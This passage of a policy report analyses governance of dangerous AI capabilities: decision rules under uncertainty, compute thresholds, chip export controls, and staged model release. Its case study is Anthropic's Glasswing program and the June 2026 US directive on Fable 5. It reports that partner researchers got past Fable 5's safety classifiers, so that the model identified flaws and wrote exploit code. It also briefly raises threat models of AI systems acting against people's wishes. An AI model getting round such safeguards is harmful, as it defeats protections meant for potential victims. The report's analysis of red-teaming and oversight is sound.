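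Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold instead. The government decides in advance what loss it could accept, say 75, and looks for options that stay below it. In the second table, only doing both stays below 75 in both futures, and adding the secure site doesn't change that. They also think a threshold suits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero despite the catastrophe.

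The threshold is hard to choose, because at 110 every option in the second table passes and at 60 none does. Lempert and his colleagues preferred regret because decision-makers do not want to look foolish afterwards for having missed a better option. A government can guard against the worst surprises by applying both tests and checking whether the answer changes when it drops the options it would never adopt.

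Robust Decision Making also has little track record on such questions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that its users cannot yet observe the long-run results of the policies they chose with it. Evaluations so far have mostly studied how people use the tools and what they think of them.

### The case for using probabilities

The philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, thinks officials should make their best guess at the probabilities and choose the policy with the best expected result. One argument for this is that any choice of policy implies a view of the probabilities. In the first table, someone who picks hardening over controls is acting as though the chance of the widespread future were above 1 in 11. Savage, the source of the minimax regret rule, also argued that uncertainty about a probability reduces to a probability. An official who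 thinks the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should act as if it were 40%.

Rules that ignore probability can also lead to large sacrifices to guard against something very unlikely. If the chance of the widespread future in the second table is 10%, controls alone have an expected loss of 29, and doing both has an expected loss of 36.7. Minimax regret still leads to doing both, and would even if the chance were one in a thousand.

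Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI risk. They write in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as players have in poker. AI risk has neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. A policy's effects are also uncertain, and sometimes it isn't clear whether it would help or hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting people's freedom because of a disputed belief does harm that nobody knows how to quantify. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly worry that the best policy under one guess may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well.

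These objections are strongest against relying on a single exact probability, which officials often do not need. They can work out the probability at which the best choice changes and ask whether the evidence clearly puts the chance above or below it. In the second table, controls alone have the smallest expected loss when the chance of the widespread future is below about 25%, and doing both is better above that. For routine hacking, the lag is already so short that a chance below 25% is hard to defend. Nobody has a comparable measurement for help with pathogens, so the evidence may not settle whether the chance is above or below the threshold. Minimax regret or a fixed threshold is more useful in that case.

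Robalino and Lempert similarly mapped the probabilities at which the tax alone beat the combination, so people who disagreed about the future could see whether their disagreement affected the decision.

### Where in the chain a measure acts

Often nobody can put even rough numbers on the losses. Bernardi and colleagues offer a simpler test, based on five steps by which AI leads to harm. A developer creates a capability (development), people get access to it (diffusion, which is close to proliferation as used here), someone uses it in a dangerous way (use), that use does some immediate damage (initial harm), and the damage has wider consequences (impact). Governments and companies can step in before any of the five.

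Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. Before development, an AI company could decide not to build a model with a certain ability, or could train the model to refuse such requests. Before diffusion, it could offer the model only through an interface it controls. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions, because they affect which capabilities exist and who has them.

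The rest are adaptation, which means trying to reduce the harm while taking the spread of AI as given. Before use, the targeted company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can threaten to punish offenders. Before initial harm, the company can train staff to recognize such emails and limit how many people can open its most sensitive files. Before the wider impact, it can keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals.

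This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that measures that act after diffusion depend less on the capability staying scarce. Staff training works the same whether ten people or ten million have the model, while a rule about who may download it loses most of its effect once anyone can get a copy.

The rule covers only the future in which capabilities spread. If they stay scarce, a defense against an attack that never comes is wasted, however late in the chain it acts. The safest choices are therefore late measures that also protect against existing dangers. Defenses against fraudulent emails are useful even without AI, because criminals sent such emails long before AI could write them, and a hospital's backup generator is useful in a storm. A defense against an attack that only advanced AI makes possible is a riskier choice.

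Some late measures depend on scarcity too. The threat of punishment works only if the police can find the offender, which is harder when millions of people could have carried out the attack than when a few dozen could. Early measures can also support later ones. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which acts before diffusion, because it gives society time to adapt. The second table shows this situation. A measure's position in the chain gives a reasonable first guess about how robust it is, but it is still necessary to look at how the measures work together.

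### Earlier attempts to sort the measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups and say that the first three contain "no regret" policies, which will help whatever happens with AI. The first group protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets. The second builds the ability to respond, for example through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. The third contains more direct protections, including early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers. They are more cautious about the fourth group, which promotes competition and open models, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

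"No regret" has a looser meaning here than "regret" does in the tables. Each of these policies takes money or attention, so in some futures a government would have done better without it. Even hardening, the best choice in the first table, has a regret of 5 if capabilities stay scarce. The label also doesn't rank the policies, so a government with a limited budget can't use it to decide which to fund first.

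Narayanan and Kapoor also differ in the futures they compare. They ask whether a policy helps both if AI is a normal technology and if it becomes superintelligent. Either could happen whether dangerous capabilities are scarce or widespread.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare ways governments might control powerful AI together. Under nonproliferation with norms of use, a few states have the technology, keep it from others and agree on how to use it. Under verifiable limits, states accept caps on AI development and let others check that they comply. Under an international monopoly, one international body controls the most advanced work. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation the most feasible, because major powers have never clearly accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that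 had no substitute. But they conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement would be most effective.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore look for steps that would help under all three arrangements. They suggest finding uses for existing institutions and starting with agreements among a few countries that others could join later. The Financial Action Task Force, which began in the G7 and now has 40 members, grew this way. They also suggest developing ways to track advanced chips and check who buys them, because all three arrangements would probably need some verification.

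But all three arrangements require governments to control something scarce, such as advanced chips. The steps hold up across different ways of keeping AI scarce, but they may not hold up if it spreads. Tracking chips has the same weakness that Toner finds in export controls, which is that it does little against small groups that need only a few chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognize part of the problem when they ask whether a verification system can survive as it becomes easier to evade.

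The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which followed workshops with more than 300 people, starts from three views of AI's future: AI is mostly hype, it is the normal technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, or it becomes an autonomous power that people may be unable to control. The federation says people with different views could support better testing of AI systems, more openness about what models can do, and more expertise in government, though for different reasons.

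These measures mostly help officials find out what is happening, which is probably why people who disagree about the future can agree on them. They don't settle how much to spend on controls or on hardening. The federation recommends some of each, including delaying broad access to capabilities that favor attackers, strengthening cyber defense and improving public health plans. It also advises policymakers to ask what evidence would count for or against the risk behind each proposal, and whether that evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in.

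### Limits of the method

**Policies affect which future arrives.** Controls are supposed to make the scarce future more likely, but the tables assume a government cannot influence which future it gets. Suppose, with the losses in the first table, that the chance of the widespread future is 50% if the government hardens and 20% if it adopts controls. Hardening then has an expected loss of 42.5 and controls have one of 38, so controls are better. If the chance were 50% either way, controls would have an expected loss of 65. With these figures, controls beat hardening only if they reduce the chance of the widespread future from 50% to below 25%.

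An American restriction changes the odds of the widespread future much less if Chinese companies release comparable open models a few months later. Hardening can also change those odds. Bernardi and colleagues expect that a better-prepared society could allow more open development, and they count that as one of the benefits of preparing. An analyst who included this effect would have to put a higher chance on the widespread future after hardening and count the value of openness, which the tables leave out.

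**Some choices cannot be undone.** The tables describe a single decision, but a government may be able to wait and learn which future arrives. Waiting is a good choice only if the measures it might need would still work if adopted later. Suppose waiting a year adds 3 to the government's loss but lets it adopt the best measure for the future it sees. Using the first table, its loss would be 23 or 63, and its regret would be 3 either way, compared with 5 for hardening at once. Now suppose that hardening is less effective if it starts a year late, so that the loss in the widespread future is 80 instead of 60. Waiting then brings the loss to 83 and the regret to 23.

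For AI, this favors caution about releasing the weights of a model with a new dangerous capability, because a developer can release them later but can never recall them. It also favors starting slow preparations early, because nobody can recover lost time. Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that caps on AI development might prevent a later international monopoly, which they think could turn out to be desirable. They also note that international bodies tend to reflect the balance of power at their founding and become outdated as it shifts. The Federation of American Scientists says that governments that act too early may lock in weak measures, while those that wait too long may face risks they can no longer reverse.

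**A measure that is robust against misuse may not be robust against loss of control.** Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of policies is the clearest example. Open models and strong competition may make society more resilient to misuse. But if the danger came from an AI system acting against people's wishes, the same policies would leave more copies of it in more places, and nobody could shut them all down.

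The conflict can also affect hardening. A utility that gives AI agents broad access to its network to fix flaws quickly is better protected against criminals, but it has more to lose if the agents misbehave. Bernardi and colleagues suggest different protections for loss of control, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and auditing AI systems' decisions. Vaccines and backup generators do little to provide either. A government worried about both dangers would need a third column in its table, for the future in which people lose control of AI. If the loss in that column could outweigh every other figure, a fixed limit on acceptable loss would be a better guide there than regret.

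## Controls on chips and computing power

Controls on computing power take effect before anyone has built a dangerous capability or obtained a copy of one. By Bernardi and colleagues' test, they therefore depend on dangerous capabilities staying scarce. Governments are still drawn to them because advanced chips are easier to count, monitor and withhold than any other input to an AI model.

### Why governments can control computing power

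An AI developer needs data, engineers, training methods and computing power. Data and methods cost almost nothing to copy, and engineers can change employers or countries, but chips are physical goods from a small number of factories. Only a few companies can make the advanced ones, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and those companies depend on sophisticated equipment and on specialized memory that is in short supply. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A government with influence over those three companies can therefore affect nearly everyone who wants to train a large model.

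Computing power is also measurable. American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The size of a training run follows from a similar sum:

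operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds × share of top speed achieved.

A developer running 50,000 H200s at 40% of top speed performs about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 58 days. The developer can calculate this before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's hacking skill until the model exists.

### The main kinds of control

Under export controls, a seller needs a government license to ship chips above a certain performance to certain countries. The licensing office can refuse or attach conditions. It has the least control after delivery, when a data center in a third country can resell the chips or rent them to a company that could not have bought them.

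Location checks are meant to close part of that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues want high-end chips to report where they are. In one proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. But a slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline. Inspectors would then have little more than a reason to visit the last registered owner. Toner doubts that features built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they could help verify an agreement between the United States and China after much more technical work.

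Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, apply to companies that rent out computing power. When the United States began allowing some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required the Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, including those who would only use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Nvidia announced on November 30 that smaller cloud companies would have to use a tool to verify the identity and location of people using its advanced chips (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Customers can get past a careless check with a shell company or a stolen account, and they can split an order among several providers.

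Training thresholds determine which developers have legal duties, but they do not stop anyone from buying or using chips. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is the leading American example. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to make well.

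The threshold usually cited for training computing power is 10^26 operations. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation from January 2025, would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that much computing power, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### What falling costs do to a threshold

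Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous capability with a training run of 10^26 operations, and training efficiency then improves sixfold a year, the recent estimate given earlier. After t years, another developer needs 10^26 / 6^t operations. The table shows how long that would take on 750 H200 chips and on eight, running at 40% of top speed. A Chinese company can rent at most about 750 at one site without triggering the American licensing rule of November 2026. Toner gives eight as an example of what someone could stack in a basement.

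| Years after the first model | Operations needed | Time on 750 chips | Time on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 21 months | 170 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months | 28 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days | 4.6 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 3 days | 9 months |

Most amateurs would take longer than these times, which don't account for the data, skill and unpublished methods that a small group would also need. Anyone who can buy faster chips would take less time.

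A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations covers the first developer to reach a capability but not those that follow, because a year later they need only a sixth as much computing power. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 delays the problem by about 15 months, or by 28 months if efficiency improves only 2.7-fold a year, the slower estimate Kembery cites.

To keep covering models with the same capability, legislators would have to divide the compute threshold by six every year. By the third year, it would cover a training run that takes a mid-sized cluster 18 days, and by the fourth, one that takes a single server nine months. Far more developers would then have legal duties. They would include universities and small companies whose models have no dangerous abilities, since a weather model can take as many operations to train as a hacking model.

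Following the frontier should be easier, because the threshold only has to stay near the largest training runs. But 10^26 operations is already a poor guide to those runs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses.

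Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some capable models, and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's advice on its own regulation usually is.

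On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, a top Anthropic model, took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to a third. If so, training Fable 5.0 again would still reach the 10^26 threshold, but after another year of progress at the same pace it would not.

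There are alternatives to computing-power thresholds. In November 2026 California published recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and after release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This would avoid the threshold problem but burden small companies unless their standards were light. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that leading developers limit themselves according to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Kaplan is interested but sees drawbacks to such a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect later training, which Z.ai credited for GLM-5.3's gains.

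Computing power probably works best as a first filter. It is easy to calculate, and if a company exceeds a set threshold, its model's capabilities can then be tested. The threshold needs to be revised regularly, and capable models below it need some other trigger for testing.

### American controls on China in late 2026

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the license requirement to foreign offices and subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, many sellers seem to have overlooked this requirement when the AI Diffusion Rule was not enforced, and the Commerce Department had to clarify in May 2026 that it was still in force.

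Sales policy had meanwhile loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. On January 15, 2026, officials began judging license applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers had to certify that American customers had enough supply, submit to independent testing in the United States, and guard against remote use by banned parties. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite the government's approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

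The policy then tightened sharply on November 19, when a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect that covers rented computing power as well as shipped chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such customers above the limit after buying the chips also needs a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that advanced chips now generally need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the government considers likely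 transit points for smuggling. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access.

The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones that work together. This suits preventing large training runs, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. It is less suited to stopping a company from running many copies of a finished model, because the copies can run in unconnected data centers with different owners.

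### Smuggling, Chinese chips and Chinese models

Smugglers have moved so many chips that the earlier controls look easy to evade. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, that is about a million chips. This estimate is uncertain because smugglers hide their shipments, but Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted, and remarked that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was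 built not to ask* (2026).

There is less evidence on China's own chip production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since then. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the controls are giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a large home market without Nvidia, which subsidies could not. This is an investment analyst's forecast of demand, and the chipmakers still have to manufacture enough chips to meet it.

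It is harder to say whether the controls have held back Chinese models. Anthropic argues that they have, and that Chinese developers have stayed close only by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing both. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it would benefit from the policy it recommends. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at attacking networks as a five-month-old Anthropic model. That result is consistent with Anthropic's argument, but also with the controls having made little difference.

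Kaplan's disclosure complicates Anthropic's case. If 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, 50,000 H200s can train one in two months, and a million smuggled chips of that speed could do 20 such runs at once. Those chips are scattered among many owners and in use for other work, but a shortage of chips for the final training run can hardly explain all of the Chinese lag. Controls may hurt Chinese companies more by limiting their experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers discover better methods by trying many that fail. Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers, which leaves fewer for research.

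### Running many agents

A model that anyone can download still needs chips to run, so controls on computing power can still matter after a capability has spread. By then, controls on training no longer affect people who only want to use the model.

Longer tasks take more computing power. Across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluator METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to finish a task rose with the time the task would take a person. An attacker who wants to run long, complicated operations against many targets therefore needs a lot of computing power, or the money to rent it.

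Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run in AISI's tests. At that rate, a hundred successful attacks would cost $4,200, ten thousand $420,000 and a million $42 million. Real targets with alert security staff would presumably cost more to attack. So a criminal gang can afford to attack every hospital in a region, but attacking every company in a large country at once would take the budget of a state or a very rich criminal organization.

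Limits on computing power do almost nothing against misuse such as getting an AI's help to make a pathogen. Someone trying to do this may need a few weeks of good advice, which a single machine can supply, and the harm comes from the organism spreading by itself.

Even for hacking, the limit loosens over time. Total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI attributes the difference largely to newer chips, so these chips help more with running agents than their raw speed would indicate. A country limited to older chips would gain less of this capacity, so export controls could matter more for running agents than for training them.

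Cloud companies are in the best position to enforce a limit, because they can notice a new customer renting thousands of chips around the clock and ask who the customer is. Monitoring only the famous AI developers would miss most of the market, since Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest is in general cloud services and in systems that choose what people see on social media. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented hardware can still be one of them, although the published file no longer is.

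More computing power also helps defenders. If both sides have the same model, the side with more chips can search more software for flaws. Toner accepts that defenders can sometimes use a newer model against attackers who have an older one. These advantages help a large software company or a national cybersecurity agency, but not a hospital that has no staff to install the fixes.

### Verdicts by target and by future

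How useful these controls are depends as much on the aim as on how quickly capabilities spread.

| Measure | Frontier target | Preventing misuse if capabilities stay scarce | Preventing misuse if they spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Useful while China makes too few chips of its own | Slow down rival developers | Limit how many agents a rival state can run, but barely affect small groups |
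| Location checks | Useful for enforcing export controls or a treaty | Help to find diverted chips | Wasted against small groups |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Useful against large hidden training runs | Make it harder to train a substitute in secret | Useful against mass attacks, not single ones |
| Training thresholds | Useful if regulators keep revising them | Useful for a year or so after a capability appears | Wasted against people who download a finished model |

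Export controls come closest to being robust when governments use them to limit who can compete at the frontier, the only use Toner finds realistic. Using them to prevent terrorism is a much riskier bet.

The 12-month lead over China that Anthropic hopes for would give defenders who need a year enough time to prepare, but only if no one outside China released comparable weights first. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, came out about six months behind the frontier. Unless Ergo owed much of its ability to Chinese open models, American open releases alone would keep the lag near six months, no matter how far Chinese developers fell behind. Chip controls therefore can't lengthen the adaptation buffer much unless governments also restrict open-weight releases, both at home and abroad.

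### What the controls cost if they are a mistake

The most immediate cost is lost business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud contracts that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The losses fall heavily on data centers in places such as Malaysia that built capacity for Chinese customers, but they are small for the industry as a whole. ABC News reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected this to rise by 75% in 2026. Chips are scarce enough that other customers will probably take much of the capacity the Chinese companies give up.

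Losing a chokepoint could be more serious. If Castellano is right and the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need, China may eventually export competitive chips without American licenses, location checks or identity rules. The United States would then have weakened every measure in the table for a temporary delay. Defenders of the controls can reply that China was already spending heavily to replace American chips, and that Chinese factories cannot use the extra revenue to buy the manufacturing equipment and memory they lack. That reply is strong for the next few years but weaker after that, because it depends on the equipment restrictions also holding.

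Surveillance is the harm that gets worse as capabilities spread, as in Toner's uranium example. In the table of training times, officials tracking one capability would have to monitor individual servers by the fourth year, and they would still miss anyone running a downloaded model at home. If the measure proved to be a mistake, it would do harm, because the monitoring powers could easily outlast their justification.

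Governments can avoid most of this by limiting the controls to large users. The November rule's limit of about 760 chips leaves nearly all students, startups and researchers alone, and a location check doesn't have to reveal what a chip is doing. After an attack by someone who used only a few chips, lowering the limit will look like the obvious response. Legislators could make that harder by writing the limit into the law and requiring a new vote to change it.

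## Staged release and limits on who may use a model

Chip controls barely affect a small group that wants to use a finished model, but limits on access can affect it directly, because anyone who wants to misuse a closed model needs an account. Staged release means giving a model first to a small, chosen group and then widening access in steps, so the choice of the first group determines which defenders get a head start.

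### From testing to general access

OpenAI set the pattern for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February but held back the largest until November for fear of misuse. People could download each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw one after release, as the developer of a closed model can.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 went roughly as follows.

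| Step | Who gets access | What is checked | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's staff | Dangerous abilities and whether the safeguards work | The developer |
| Outside testing | Government institutes and private testers | The same, plus attempts to get past the safeguards | The developer, after hearing the results |
| Trusted partners | Organizations that maintain critical software | The partner's own security | The developer, and in June 2026 the government |
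| Verified professionals | Security workers who need fewer restrictions | Whether their work is legitimate | The developer |
| General access | Any customer | Prompts and answers as they pass, and patterns of abuse afterwards | The developer |

Government testing before release is voluntary in the United States. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed federal agencies to set up a framework in which developers could share a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners, according to S&P Global (2026).

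A developer can also give different groups different versions of one model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with fewer safeguards. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important safeguard, a set of smaller AI systems called classifiers that read each request and answer and block any that look like harmful hacking.

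Defensive and offensive requests often look alike, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to search a company's own code for flaws may get a refusal. As a result, a trick that gets slightly past the filter usually unlocks only harmless behavior. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a particular dangerous behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

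### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, along with Project Glasswing, the program that gave defenders access to it. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). About 50 organizations took part in the first weeks. Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

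By May 22, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic had reported many of the 530 only weeks earlier, but some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked it to slow down.

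Glasswing therefore worked very well for companies with the staff to act on what the model found, but did much less for others. The first group included few power, water, health care, communications and hardware companies. On June 2 Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many from those industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were about 0.1% of it.

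The small number of partners is less of a problem than it seems, because Anthropic chose ones whose software many others depend on. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers get the fix without needing access to the model. But a hospital benefits only if it installs the fix, and Microsoft won't find flaws in a scheduling system that the hospital commissioned for itself. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend AI-assisted testing for hospitals, schools, power grids, small businesses and government systems that cannot defend themselves.

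At first, outsiders could not learn much from the partners either. Anthropic's agreements required confidentiality until May, when the company let partners publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government used export law to cut off foreign access to it.

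| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for any foreign national to use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| June 14 | Security leaders publish an open letter asking the government to reverse the order |
| June 18 | Four members of the House, two from each party, ask for the legal basis and the evidence |
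| June 23 | A legal technology company sues |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a list of named organizations to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

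Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports Lutnick's warning that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might get hold of the models. He did not explain what those services could do with them. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available.

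**The legal basis for the Anthropic directive was weak.** Commerce can send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of sale. Officials regularly use these letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Lutnick cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the license requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

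It is also unclear whether using a model on someone else's server is an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But under the Commerce Department's 2016 guidance, potential access to technology is not a release of it, and Fable 5's users never see its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might answer by pointing to the risk of distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rules leave out compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

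Members of Congress also objected to the procedure, asking in a letter whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

The directive produced little direct security because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could immediately get the same help from other models. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed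 for defensive work.

Anthropic improved its safeguards while the controls were in force. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more innocent coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. These are gains, but a company can do all of this while its model is running. There is also little sign that the government used the time for the hardening the official had described. Lutnick's explanations for easing the controls were about Anthropic's safeguards and, as Bove (2026) reports, about making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

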